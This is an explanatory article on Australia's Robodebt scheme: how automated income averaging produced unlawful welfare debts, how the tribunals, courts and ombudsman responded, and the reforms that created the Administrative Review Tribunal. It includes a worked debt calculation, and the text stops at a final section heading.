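# Robodebt, computer-made decisions and the accountability of automated government in Australia

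## How Australian law checks government decisions without a bill of rights

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated calculation of past income to claim money back from current and former welfare recipients, in a scheme commonly known as Robodebt. The calculation had no lawful basis. The legal scholar Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people and puts the eventual cost of refunds, cancelled debts and settlements at $2.4 billion. In an unrelated case in 2018, a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a "decision" in law, because no official had reached the conclusion set out in it.

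Both episodes tested a system of review that Parliament built in the 1970s, when officials read paper files and signed their own letters. Parliament created a general tribunal, an ombudsman and a simpler route to the courts on the recommendation of the Kerr Committee, which reported in 1971. Ng (2021), in *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State*, points out that the designers took human decision-makers for granted. Carney calls what happened under Robodebt "an almost total breakdown of the institutional checks and balances". What each of these checks can do depends partly on Australia's lack of a bill of rights.

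### No entrenched rights

The Australian Constitution mostly sets out the structure of a federation. It contains a few specific guarantees, such as just terms when the federal government acquires property, and the High Court has found that it implies a freedom of political communication. But it has no general bill of rights, and Australia has no federal human rights act like Britain's. Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have human rights statutes, but these are aimed at their own public authorities, not federal agencies. Someone with a federal welfare debt therefore cannot ask a court to cancel it as a breach of a constitutional right to social security or dignity.

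Parliament can change the rules by ordinary statute, so long as the subject falls within its constitutional powers. It can tighten the conditions for a payment, make claimants prove more, or authorise a computer to decide. Ng et al. (2020) argue that administrative law adapts more easily to new challenges in countries whose constitutions include explicit human-rights frameworks. Judges in those countries can apply a broadly worded right to a technology nobody foresaw, whereas an Australian judge usually has to find the objection in the statute itself or in the general principles of administrative law.

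An official who demands money needs legal authority, which for welfare debts must come from a statute. Courts also presume that officials must observe procedural fairness, called natural justice in older cases. Unless Parliament has clearly excluded this duty, officials must tell people the case against them and hear their answer.

A 1977 welfare case, *Green v Daniels*, shows how far the requirement of legal authority can reach by itself. The federal government was refusing unemployment payments to school leavers until the next school year began. Within months of the challenge, the High Court held this unlawful because the department had replaced the conditions Parliament set for the payment with a rule of its own. The claimant did not need a right to social security to win. AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) contrasts the speed of that ruling, obtained with old-fashioned remedies,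 with the nearly two years for which Robodebt had by then run uncorrected under a much more elaborate system.

### One debt, three stages

An invented case illustrates the distinction that system rests on. A woman on the unemployment payment also works casual shifts in a café. Services Australia, the agency that pays federal benefits (the Department of Human Services, or DHS, in the Robodebt years), tells her that it has overpaid her by $3,000 because she under-reported her wages. She believes the agency counted wages she earned before her claim began.

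Her first step is internal review, in which another officer of the agency, generally an authorised review officer, reconsiders the decision. She has to complete this step before she can seek review outside the agency.

The next step is the Tribunal, which was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) until October 2024 and has been the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) since. Welfare applicants pay nothing and the procedure is informal. The Tribunal conducts merits review, in which its members "stand in the shoes" of the original decision-maker and must reach the correct or preferable decision. Donnelly (2024) describes this approach as de novo, meaning that the Tribunal considers the matter afresh. So a member can read a welfare recipient's payslips, hear her evidence, find that the true overpayment was $400 and substitute that figure. The Tribunal can change a wrong decision without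 her having to show that anyone broke the law.

If she loses, and has used any second hearing open to her inside the Tribunal, she can appeal to the Federal Court, but only on a question of law. A person can also ask a court directly for judicial review of an agency's decision. On either route the judge decides whether the decision was lawful and does not redo the calculation. If the Tribunal member had refused to look at her payslips, or had applied the wrong section of the Act, the court could set the decision aside and send the case back. A second member, acting lawfully, might still arrive at $3,000. In July 2026, for example, the Federal Court set aside an ART decision in a dispute over a film tax offset and returned the matter to the ART (Federal Court of Australia, 2026).

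Mason CJ explained this division in the High Court of Australia's *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v. Bond and Others* (1990). He reasoned that Parliament had set up a tribunal in 1975 specifically to review the merits, and could hardly have meant to give the Federal Court the same work two years later. He also thought that letting judges generally review officials' findings of fact would radically change the relationship between courts and government. A decision made with no evidence can be unlawful, but a judge cannot intervene merely because they would have weighed the evidence differently.

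Merits review catches more kinds of error than judicial review, and for most people it is cheaper and quicker, but a tribunal cannot settle what a statute means. Huggins (2021) explains in *Addressing Disconnection* that, under Australia's strict separation of judicial power, only courts can conclusively interpret a statute, and only when a real dispute about someone's rights or duties is before them. Courts do not give advisory opinions, so an agency that designs a computer system on a mistaken reading of its Act cannot get a binding correction at the design stage. Huggins notes that software can then repeat the mistake on a far larger scale than human officers would.

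### Where judicial review comes from

Judicial review of federal action has three main legal sources. Parliament could repeal two of them, but not section 75(v) of the Constitution, which gives the High Court jurisdiction whenever a person seeks mandamus, prohibition or an injunction against "an officer of the Commonwealth". Mandamus compels an official to perform a duty, prohibition stops an official from exceeding a power, and an injunction restrains unlawful behaviour.

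The High Court of Australia showed how firmly this holds in *Plaintiff S157/2002 v Commonwealth of Australia* (2003). Parliament had put a clause in the Migration Act that, read literally, barred every court from reviewing most visa decisions. A man whose claim for refugee protection had failed wanted to argue that the tribunal had relied on damaging material without showing it to him. The Court held that the clause would be invalid if it removed the Court's section 75(v) jurisdiction, so it read the clause more narrowly. On that reading, the clause did not protect decisions affected by jurisdictional error, which is an error serious enough to take the official outside the power that Parliament conferred. Gleeson CJ explained that Parliament may define the duties and powers of officials but cannot stop the Court from enforcing the law Parliament has made.

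McDonald (2010) takes the phrase "minimum provision of judicial review" from the case and examines a subtler technique, the no-invalidity clause, under which breaching certain statutory requirements does not make a decision invalid. A person can still go to court, but the judge may find little to enforce. The constitutional guarantee therefore protects access to a court much better than it protects the content of the rules, and it does not help a person whose payment Parliament has lawfully cut.

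Section 39B of the Judiciary Act 1903 gives the Federal Court a matching jurisdiction over federal officers, and power to hear disputes arising under federal statutes. In practice, most cases of this kind start there. Ng notes that courts have read "officer" in section 75(v) to mean a natural person with a formal appointment, so a fully automated output may not involve an officer at all. A challenger might instead target the officials responsible for the system, but Ng found no definitive ruling on the point.

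### "Decision" as a gateway

Parliament intended the remaining source, the *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977* (ADJR Act), to be the convenient one. The Act replaced the choice among old writs with a single application and a list of grounds (Federal Register of Legislation, 1977). Applicants can challenge a decision because it breached natural justice, was not authorised by the relevant statute, involved an error of law, or had no evidence to support it. Another ground, the rigid application of a policy without regard to the merits of the particular case, seems well suited to decisions made by software. The Act also has a procedure for obtaining written reasons.

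To use any of this, an applicant needs a decision of an administrative character made under an enactment. The Act also covers an agency's conduct leading up to a decision and its failure to make one, but both of these depend on what "decision" means. The Act does not define the word. It only lists examples, which include "making a declaration, demand or requirement" and end with doing or refusing to do "any other act or thing".

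The High Court defined a reviewable "decision" in *Bond*. The broadcasting regulator had held an inquiry into the businessman Alan Bond, who controlled several companies with television and radio licences. It concluded that Bond would not be found a fit and proper person to hold a licence, and that the companies were therefore no longer fit to hold theirs. Bond and the companies sought review of eighteen findings and rulings.

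Mason CJ held that a reviewable decision is one that a statute provides for, and that it will generally be "final or operative and determinative, at least in a practical sense". It must also be substantive, not procedural. The finding about the companies was reviewable because the broadcasting statute made their fitness a formal precondition for suspending or revoking a licence. The finding about Bond himself was not reviewable because, although it was an essential step in the regulator's reasoning, the statute did not provide for it.

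He drew support from the wording of the Act, whose examples mostly describe outcomes. Parliament would not have needed to deal separately with preparatory "conduct" if every step already counted as a decision. He also feared that litigation over each step would interrupt the work of government. Refusing an adjournment, for instance, is conduct, and a person can challenge it only as a flaw in procedure. A court reviewing the final decision can still examine the intermediate findings and reasoning that led to it. Toohey and Gaudron JJ agreed with the result but would not have confined "decision" to substantive matters.

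For the woman with the café job, a letter inviting her to confirm her earnings would probably be only a step towards a decision, while a determination that she owes $3,000 would be a decision. The test in *Bond* identifies which conclusions count as decisions, on the assumption that somebody reached them. The 2018 tax case depended on the separate question of whether an official's mental process is part of the definition. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper, still defines a primary decision in the words of *Bond*. If there is no decision, she loses the conveniences of the ADJR Act, but she can still try section 39B or section 75(v), neither of which uses the word.

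### Investigators without the power to overturn

Courts and tribunals wait for someone to bring a case, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman can also investigate on its own initiative, typically where a problem looks systemic, according to the Fitzroy Legal Service, a community legal centre. The office takes complaints free of charge and can require agencies to produce documents and answer questions. According to the office's *Functions and Decision-Making Powers of the Ombudsman*, if the Ombudsman finds that an agency acted unlawfully, unreasonably or otherwise wrongly, it tells the agency and recommends a remedy. If the agency does nothing, the Ombudsman can report to the Prime Minister and to Parliament.

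The Commonwealth Ombudsman can sanction agencies only through publicity. It cannot overturn a decision or substitute its own, and it acknowledges in its internal policy that it cannot compel an agency to carry out a recommendation. It also cannot investigate ministers' own actions, although the legal information service AustLII points out that it can investigate officials' advice to ministers. The Ombudsman may form the opinion that a scheme is unlawful, but only a court can make that conclusion binding.

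A royal commission is a temporary public inquiry into a single subject. The government sets it up and writes its terms of reference. Under the Royal Commissions Act 1902, it can summon witnesses, question them on oath and demand documents, and refusal is an offence. It cannot convict anyone, cancel a debt or award compensation, and its work ends once it has reported. Governments can and do reject its recommendations. Carney records that the government refused the Robodebt royal commission's recommendation to end the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information law.

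### Automation before Robodebt

Computers had been making or shaping federal decisions for well over a decade when Robodebt began. A 2001 provision let the head of the social security department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Ng reports that by 2003 the agencies using automated systems included the tax office and the departments of Defence and Veterans' Affairs.

The Administrative Review Council, which advised the Attorney-General on the system for reviewing government decisions, published its study of the practice, *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*, in November 2004. Programs at that time applied fixed rules to the facts of a case. A CIO news report from the period, *Government review finds humans better experts than software*, listed Centrelink, the welfare agency that later became part of DHS, among the heaviest users.

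The Council saw a case for such systems because a well-built program could reduce human error, which was likely given frequent amendments, ambiguous drafting, high staff turnover and pressure of work. But it wanted people to keep control of, and responsibility for, decisions, and it set out 27 principles of good practice. In February 2007, a working group from several agencies produced a practical guide based on these principles. The Ombudsman's office later took over the guide, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025) is a recent edition.

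None of this was binding. The Council no longer existed by 2021, when Ng suggested reviving it to examine large programs before their launch. Parliament did so in 2024, when it created the new Tribunal.

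## How Robodebt calculated debts, and why the calculation was unlawful

Robodebt automated income averaging, a calculation that welfare officers had used sparingly since at least the mid-1990s. Averaging means dividing a person's earnings over a year or some other period equally across its fortnights, and treating the result as what the person earned in each one. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation into six people involved in the scheme, officers originally averaged only after a full investigation had failed to show how much of someone's annual income they had earned while on benefits. Under Robodebt, averaging became the default unless a recipient produced evidence against it.

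The program applied fixed rules that people had written, rather than learning from data as machine-learning systems do. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (AIhub, 2023), by University of Melbourne academics, argues that because the algorithm was so simple, its harms were entirely predictable from the start.

### From tax record to debt notice

Employers report to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) what they have paid each employee in a financial year, which runs from July to June. DHS obtained these figures, known as pay-as-you-go (PAYG) data, and a program compared them with the earnings people had declared each fortnight while on benefits. The first round covered 866,857 possible overpayments from the three years to June 2013. The government later extended the scheme to income up to June 2018.

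When the two sets of figures did not match, the program generated a letter. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), DHS told recipients that the tax office's information differed from what they had told Centrelink, and gave them a set time to confirm or update the information. If they did not, DHS would rely on the tax office's figure and they might have to repay money.

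DHS applied averaging to people who ignored the letter or could not explain the difference with payslips or bank statements, and to many others who replied. The overview of the royal commission's final report, reproduced in the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes recipients who logged on, saw the correct employer and annual total, and confirmed both. Nobody warned them that DHS would then spread the total over the whole period the employer had nominated, which was often the entire financial year, even for someone who had worked only part of it.

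For each fortnight on benefits, the program then compared the average with what the person could earn before their payment fell. If the average was higher, DHS treated the person as overpaid, sent a debt notice and could add a 10 per cent penalty, which it called a recovery fee. It deducted repayments from current recipients' benefits. Former recipients had to enter a repayment arrangement, and those who did not respond could face debt collectors and lose their tax refunds.

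The scheme changed its name several times. Services Australia lists a manual version, then the Online Compliance Intervention, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. Averaging continued through all of them until November 2019.

### The work that officers no longer did

Before 2015, a mismatch with tax data was a reason to start an inquiry. According to the royal commission's overview, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to check for a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply more exact pay records. DHS might raise a debt only after these steps.

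This took time, and the tax office sent DHS far more matches than its staff could check. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a DHS manager said in November 2014 that the matches covered 260,000 people for a single financial year, while DHS had capacity for about 30,000 reviews. Officials had been looking for a way to avoid the checking since early that year. In an April email, one director asked why DHS needed "additional verification" before it used data from a trusted third party.

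An employer's tax return could state a person's income for the year correctly without showing what they earned in a particular fortnight. Officers used to ask employers for that information. Robodebt instead required recipients to show that they had not earned the averaged amounts.

Many people could not document their earnings. DHS was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people did not want a former boss to know that they had been on benefits. DHS wrote to former recipients at the last postal address on its records, or through an online government account that they might no longer check.

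In DHS's 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The royal commission concluded in its overview that officials could reasonably have expected most cases to end in automated averaging once the online version began. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online process.

DHS also made it harder to reach a person who could help. An early design paper, from March 2014, included a free telephone number that people could call to discuss the figures. When the online version began, staff left the compliance division's number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. Compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and the software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It could also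 count the same wages twice if an employer's name appeared differently in the two sets of records.

### A worked example

Suppose a man works from July to December and earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, $13,000 in all. He then loses his job and claims an unemployment payment. He earns nothing in the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year and truthfully reports no income, so he receives exactly what the law allows.

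In this example, recipients can earn $104 a fortnight without losing any benefit. They lose 50 cents for each dollar between $104 and $254, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. The real rates differed between payments and changed over the years.

The man's employer reported the whole financial year as his period of employment, so the program divides his $13,000 in earnings by 26 and assigns him $500 for every fortnight, including those when he had no job.

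| Part of the averaged $500 | Rate of reduction | Reduction in benefit |
|---|---|---|
| First $104 | None | $0.00 |
| Next $150 (from $104 to $254) | 50 cents in the dollar | $75.00 |
| Last $246 (from $254 to $500) | 60 cents in the dollar | $147.60 |
| Total per fortnight | | $222.60 |

Over his 13 fortnights on benefits, the supposed overpayment comes to $2,893.80. The recovery fee adds $289.38, so DHS demands $3,183.18 from him, although he owes nothing.

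If the employer had entered the exact dates, the program would have averaged the $13,000 over July to December, calculated $1,000 for each fortnight before his claim, and produced no debt. Employers did not have to enter exact dates, because the tax office accepted the financial year as the period.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. For example, a woman might receive the same benefit all year, earn $200 every second fortnight and declare none of it. Under the assumed rates, she should have lost $48 in each of the 13 fortnights she worked, or $624 in total. But her average income is only $100 a fortnight, below the $104 limit, so the program finds no overpayment.

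Before the scheme began, DHS's own modelling showed that averaging increased debts overall. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cites a December 2014 planning document, based on the 866,857 matched records, in which the increase was about 13 per cent. The errors did not cancel out, and an average could not distinguish someone who had reported correctly from someone who had under-reported.

Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who analysed departmental data for the royal commission, wrote about the problem in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that his reaction at the time was "they can't possibly have done that" (*Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*).

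### Why an average could not prove a debt

Australian law calculates these benefits by the fortnight so that people get support when they have little or no other income. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) sets out the steps for youth allowance, a payment for young people. The official starts with the maximum fortnightly rate, works out the person's income for that fortnight, subtracts the reduction required by the income test, and divides by 14 to get a daily rate. During the Robodebt years, the Act counted income "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received".

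An overpayment is the difference between what DHS paid for a period and what the Social Security Act 1991 required it to pay. If the person was not entitled to part of the payment, section 1223(1) of the Act makes that part a debt. Because the debt arises from the Act, DHS could not create one by announcing it. Before sending a debt notice, officials had to form an opinion that the person owed a debt of a particular amount. The High Court explained that they must form this opinion reasonably, on the information they have and with a correct understanding of the law.

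In the example, DHS knows that the man earned $13,000 in the year. He might have earned $500 every fortnight, $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or the whole sum in a single month. An official with no other evidence has no reason to assume the first. The man's failure to answer a letter is not evidence of when he worked, because people fail to answer letters for many unrelated reasons. Joel Townsend, the director of Monash Law Clinics, told LSJ, a legal journal, that officials cannot "reach a state of satisfaction" about a past fortnight by averaging an annual figure.

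DHS staff read the law differently. According to a minute circulated in the department in June 2014, which cited section 1068-G8 of the Act, the legislation did not prevent averaging, and only departmental policy confined it to a last resort. The government also has a fairness argument. Recipients have a legal duty to report their income, and it would be odd if someone could keep an overpayment by reporting inaccurately and then staying silent.

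The High Court gave that argument some weight in *Chaplin*. Matthew Chaplin had mistakenly reported his pay after tax instead of before tax. His weekly payslips did not show which days he had worked, so officials could not always tell which benefit fortnight he had earned the money in. The Court held that officials could count such pay in the fortnight he received it. It did not think Parliament had meant officials to make extensive inquiries, or to let people profit from withholding information they should have given.

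Yet a weekly payslip at least shows when the person was paid, unlike an annual total. The Court also pointed to section 192 of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which lets officials require people to provide relevant information. DHS had that power throughout Robodebt and could have used it to get records from employers, as its officers had done before.

This defect does not make all averaging unlawful, because the average for someone who worked all year on a fixed salary is their actual income. The Federal Court of Australia's declarations, to which the government consented in 2021, therefore cover only debts for which officials relied solely on tax office data to assume that a person had earned more than they reported, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate.

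The scheme had two other legal problems. The letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us", but DHS did not issue them under any provision that obliged people to answer. The 10 per cent fee was a penalty, and to impose it officials needed evidence that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. Income averaging could not prove an overpayment, so it could hardly prove this offence. The royal commission's overview finds no sign that anyone considered whether DHS had grounds to charge the fee.

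### The 2014 advice

DSS, the department responsible for the law, identified the main defect before the scheme existed. DHS officials presented the idea to DSS in October 2014. One DSS officer later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had at first thought the proposal laughable, and another said it was so bad that it had made them want to swear. Neither told DHS this at the time, but at the end of October a DSS officer began seeking internal advice.

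The first reply came on 7 November from a DSS policy official, who called the proposal flawed because averaging employment income over a long period "does not accord with legislation". The amount of a debt could therefore be wrong in law, and the official could not see how a DHS officer could validly decide it. He also could not see how DSS would defend such decisions in a tribunal or court, particularly when DHS could ask employers for the information.

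He also said that some debts would be too high and that DSS could not risk letting any of them "reach a tribunal". If a recipient asked for a review, DHS would have to investigate the debt fully after all. He thought it misleading to suggest that people could challenge a debt only by supplying evidence, and warned that the design might discourage them from appealing.

In July 2014, a DHS lawyer raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts and suggested telling people of a "possible debt" without naming an amount. The director in charge replied that this would appear to defeat the purpose. According to evidence given to the royal commission, staff concluded from their talks with the legal division that internal review and appeal would deal with the risk of inaccurate debts.

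A DSS lawyer gave the formal legal advice on 18 December 2014. It was a single sentence, to the effect that a debt calculated by smoothing income over a year or other set period "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". It was more cautious than the policy advice and gave no reasons or references to particular sections. Even so, it cast doubt on the legal basis of the whole scheme, and DSS managers already took the problem seriously. In November, one had told senior colleagues that they would drop the idea and inform DHS once the legal advice arrived.

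DSS did not pass on its conclusions before the Christmas break. In early 2015 it warned DHS that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet that March did not mention averaging or any legal difficulty. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, DSS officials at first withheld the 2014 advice.

Changing the law would have been difficult. The royal commission pointed out in its overview that Parliament would have had to change the rules years after people had claimed and received payments under them. The commission expected that such a bill would have met opposition in Parliament and from the public.

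### Scale and harm

A limited release of the online version began in July 2016, and its last stage involved about 1,000 people. From September, DHS sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

The Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of about $4,070 each. It had collected about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. Carney more recently counted 526,000 people. The court's figures, which a different judge repeated in 2026, cover debts that DHS based wholly or partly on averaging. They exclude about 200,000 other members of the class action, most of whose debts DHS had worked out from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied.

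Reports of harm reached the government within months. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried accounts of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom first heard of the debt from a debt collector. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, the main body representing community welfare organisations, wrote to the Minister for Human Services. It explained that averaging was producing inaccurate debts and objected that DHS was charging the penalty without establishing that it had contacted the person.

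For the 2021 settlement hearing, the court received 680 objections to the proposed terms, many from people who described financial hardship, anxiety, and shame at being treated as welfare cheats. Some wrote of suicidal thoughts. One mother told the court that her son had died by suicide after the government demanded repayment of a debt that she said he did not owe. The objectors were about 0.1 per cent of the class and had chosen to write, so their accounts cannot show how common such experiences were.

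In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Beach J referred to many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt. The class action settled without a full trial, so the court did not examine the causes of individual deaths. Suicide seldom has a single cause. The 2026 settlement does allow compensation for people who developed a recognised psychiatric illness because of a class member's death.

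## What the Tribunal found about Robodebt, and why it changed nothing

The DSS official who warned in 2014 against letting averaged debts reach a tribunal was right about the outcome. Recipients began taking these debts to the AAT, and most of the members who considered averaging would not accept it as proof. Emilios Kyrou, a judge and President of the Tribunal, gives the royal commission's figures in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024). Between 2016 and 2022, the AAT made 431 first-tier decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case.

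The AAT heard welfare cases at two tiers. At the first, a member questioned the applicant in private, and DHS did not normally attend. Either side could then ask for a second hearing in another division, where both had to appear and the AAT usually published its decision.

### Carney's rulings

One of the first-tier members was the legal scholar Terry Carney, who had worked at the Tribunal for almost 40 years, according to InDaily's *Key speaker set to front robodebt inquiry* (2023). In a case he decided in March 2017, he required DHS to answer specific legal questions in writing and invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend. Its written submissions did not answer two of his questions or discuss whether averaging was lawful.

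Carney set the debt aside. He held that an average from PAYG data was not enough to prove an overpayment, and so could not create a legal debt. This was close to the internal advice DSS had received in 2014. In his 2026 article, Carney adds that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption that recipients had steady incomes.

He ruled against the scheme four more times that year. According to ABC News (2023), Cabinet rejected the renewal of his appointment in September 2017, the month of his fifth ruling, and he told the royal commission that this "came as a surprise". The dates alone do not show that he lost the post because of his rulings. The royal commission found that officials had not told even the departmental secretary about the adverse decisions, so ministers may not have known about his rulings.

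### How DHS contained the decisions

A first-tier decision bound DHS only in that applicant's case, and it did not bind other AAT members. The AAT did not publish these decisions, partly to protect applicants' privacy, so a recipient preparing an appeal had no easy way to find out that other people had won on the same point.

At the second tier, DHS would have had to defend averaging in person, and lawyers and journalists could have read the ruling. That ruling would not have been a binding precedent either, but the losing side could have appealed to the Federal Court, which could settle the law. People who had won at the first tier had no reason to ask for another hearing, so it was up to DHS to take their cases further.

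Applicants who had lost could also go to the second tier, but might still not get a public ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) cites Tribunal figures showing that up to 81 per cent of Centrelink cases settled at that stage in 2022–23.

DHS did not appeal any of the adverse decisions to the AAT's second tier. Its lawyers reviewed them, concluded that the AAT had made no error of law, and so saw no ground for a challenge. That was a weak reason, because any party unhappy with the first result could seek a second hearing, which considered the merits afresh. And if the rulings contained no legal error, DHS had no good reason to keep raising debts in the way they rejected.

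According to Kyrou, a May 2018 recommendation not to pursue one case gave the franker reason that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

DHS kept using averaging on the grounds that not every member had rejected it. It helped prolong this disagreement by not telling members in later cases about rulings such as Carney's. Some of the members who accepted averaging might have decided differently if they had seen his reasons.

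Disorganisation played a part too. The manager of DHS's appeals branch, who had not read the 2017 ruling, told the royal commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the AAT made each year (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per person. The commission found that neither DHS nor DSS had a system for reviewing Tribunal decisions or raising significant ones with senior officers.

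Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because DHS considered whether to challenge Carney's March 2017 decision and concluded that it had no grounds. The Canberra Times quotes the commission's finding that the failure to appeal "shielded" DSS from the bad publicity that would have followed if the public had known what the decisions said and how many there were.

### The duty to appeal or comply

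Australian government agencies have to behave as model litigants. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, this includes dealing with claims promptly, acting in accordance with legal principle, and not pursuing appeals that have no reasonable prospect of success. DHS could cite the last requirement to argue that it was right not to appeal. If its lawyers thought the AAT had made no legal error, an appeal would have wasted public money and put a welfare recipient through another hearing.

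That argument only works if DHS then accepted the rulings, but it neither heeded them nor appealed to a court. Murphy J, approving the class action settlement in 2021, said that the government could have spared people hardship and distress if it had "paid heed to the Tribunal decisions" or, if it disagreed, had appealed to a court for a final answer.

The royal commission found that DHS breached its model litigant duty by not telling the AAT about Carney's decision when later cases raised the same question. Separately, the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 requires the departmental secretary to have due regard to relevant Tribunal decisions, which the secretary could not do without knowing about them.

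Carney calls the conduct a form of "litigational gaming" and relates it to what American lawyers call administrative non-acquiescence, in which an agency obeys a ruling in the case at hand but refuses to apply it to anyone else. An American agency that does this is usually resisting a published judgment that other claimants can cite, but recipients of averaged debts did not know there were any rulings to cite.

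### How few debts reached the Tribunal

Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebts reached the Tribunal. The royal commission's 431 and 114 decisions together would make it nearer one in 1,500. The cases were hard to count because DHS had not labelled them, so staff had to search debt files by hand for runs of identical fortnightly earnings, which most recipients would never have had.

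Nobody knows how many people asked for an internal review and then gave up. During Robodebt, DHS added a step that the law did not require, in which the original decision-maker looked at the case again before an authorised review officer did. DHS aimed to complete internal reviews within 49 days but sometimes took much longer.

DHS also delayed or refused to make the final decision that a person needed before going to the Tribunal. Carney, citing evidence to the royal commission, describes this as a deliberate practice. It left people to keep arguing with DHS or abandon their complaint.

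After giving evidence in January 2023, Carney told ABC News that if DHS had acted on his decisions, Robodebt might have affected "only a few hundred people". That figure is too low, because DHS had already raised averaged debts against almost 100,000 people before his first ruling in March 2017. Stopping the scheme then would still have spared most of the people who eventually received an averaged debt.

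### The replacement Tribunal

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the AAT's successor publish first-tier welfare decisions that reached significant conclusions of law or had implications for policy. It also recommended that Services Australia and DSS identify such decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the government revive the Administrative Review Council. Parliament acted on the recommendations on publication and the Council when it created the ART, which opened in October 2024.

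Under the new Act, the ART must publish a decision if its President considers that it involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy or administration. Centrelink still does not attend first-tier hearings by default, but the ART can now order an agency to attend, so a member in Carney's position could compel it to come and answer questions.

The largest change is the Guidance and Appeals Panel, which has two or three members, at least one of them the President or a deputy president. The President can send it an undecided application that raises an issue of significance to administrative decision-making, if the referral is in the interests of justice. The President can also refer a decision the ART has already made, if a party asks and the decision raises a significant issue or may contain an error of fact or law that affected the result.

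The Panel hears the case afresh and can take new evidence, and the agency has to take part. If the case raises a significant issue, the Panel's ruling becomes a "Tribunal guidance decision" unless the President declares otherwise. Section 110 of the Act then requires other members, except judges, to consider the ruling when they think a case raises similar facts or issues, but they can still reach a different result.

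Section 110 applies to the Tribunal's members and does not oblige the agency to do anything in other people's cases. Kyrou expects an agency will "in effect" have to follow a Panel ruling unless it appeals to the Federal Court, because it would otherwise keep losing. That is a reasonable prediction for people who seek review, but Robodebt collected most of its money from people who did not.

The Act therefore also provides routes that do not depend on individual appeals. Senior members must watch for systemic problems in the cases they supervise and report them to the President. The President must inform the relevant ministers and agencies, and the Administrative Review Council. Once notified, an agency has three months to tell the Council what it has done.

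The Council's members include the President, the Ombudsman and the Australian Information Commissioner, and its reports go to Parliament through the Attorney-General. The government stopped funding the old Council in the 2015–16 budget, just as Robodebt was beginning.

### Whether the new system would have caught Robodebt

Kyrou believes that it would, and that the Tribunal would have acted by March 2017. On his account, a senior member would have reported Carney's ruling to the President, who would have sent the next averaging case to the Panel. DHS would have had to appear and defend its method. The Panel would have published its ruling, and other members would have had to consider it.

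The one way Kyrou sees for DHS to have avoided a ruling on averaging was to settle the case on terms that suited the applicant. The Panel would then probably have made an order by consent. But the President could have warned ministers and the Council at the same time, so DHS could not have kept the issue quiet by settling with one applicant. Kyrou was speaking in March 2024, before the Act was in force, about a body he would lead.

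Carney is more sceptical, though he thinks the new powers are a considerable advance and have largely closed off the gaming of appeals. The Tribunal can only notice a pattern in the cases it receives, and an automated scheme can produce debts far faster than people can challenge them. Even when the Tribunal reports a problem, the law does not guarantee that a department will fix it or meet the three-month deadline.

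The first real test had a mixed result. In August 2024, in its last weeks, the AAT rejected a different method that DSS had used to allocate income to fortnights. DSS had paused recovery of the affected debts, but it announced that October that it would review them using its own interpretation of the law, not the Tribunal's. Kyrou acted quickly, issuing the new Tribunal's first notice of a systemic issue in December, but the Council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry. Unlike the Robodebt rulings, this dispute was public, but DSS still did not adopt the Tribunal's reading.

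Publication also depends on how the President uses the power. Carney reports that the ART had published 104 welfare decisions by the end of July 2025. It had finalised 4,358 welfare cases by the end of June. Most cases depend on individual facts and may deserve privacy, so the low proportion does not prove that the ART is withholding important rulings. But second-tier welfare hearings, which were open to the public at the AAT, are closed at the ART, so outsiders are less likely to notice an important case that the President has overlooked.

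The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated four agencies in 2024 and found that they rarely started test cases and knew little about how to escalate one. Services Australia had improved since Robodebt, and one of its branches now checked every incoming Tribunal decision for wider implications.

In May 2025, the revived Administrative Review Council decided to examine the new legislation's provisions on social security appeals. A Senate committee had recommended that it do so with the royal commission's findings in mind. In 2026, the Council completed a statement of position on how agencies should implement court and tribunal decisions.

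### The push for speed

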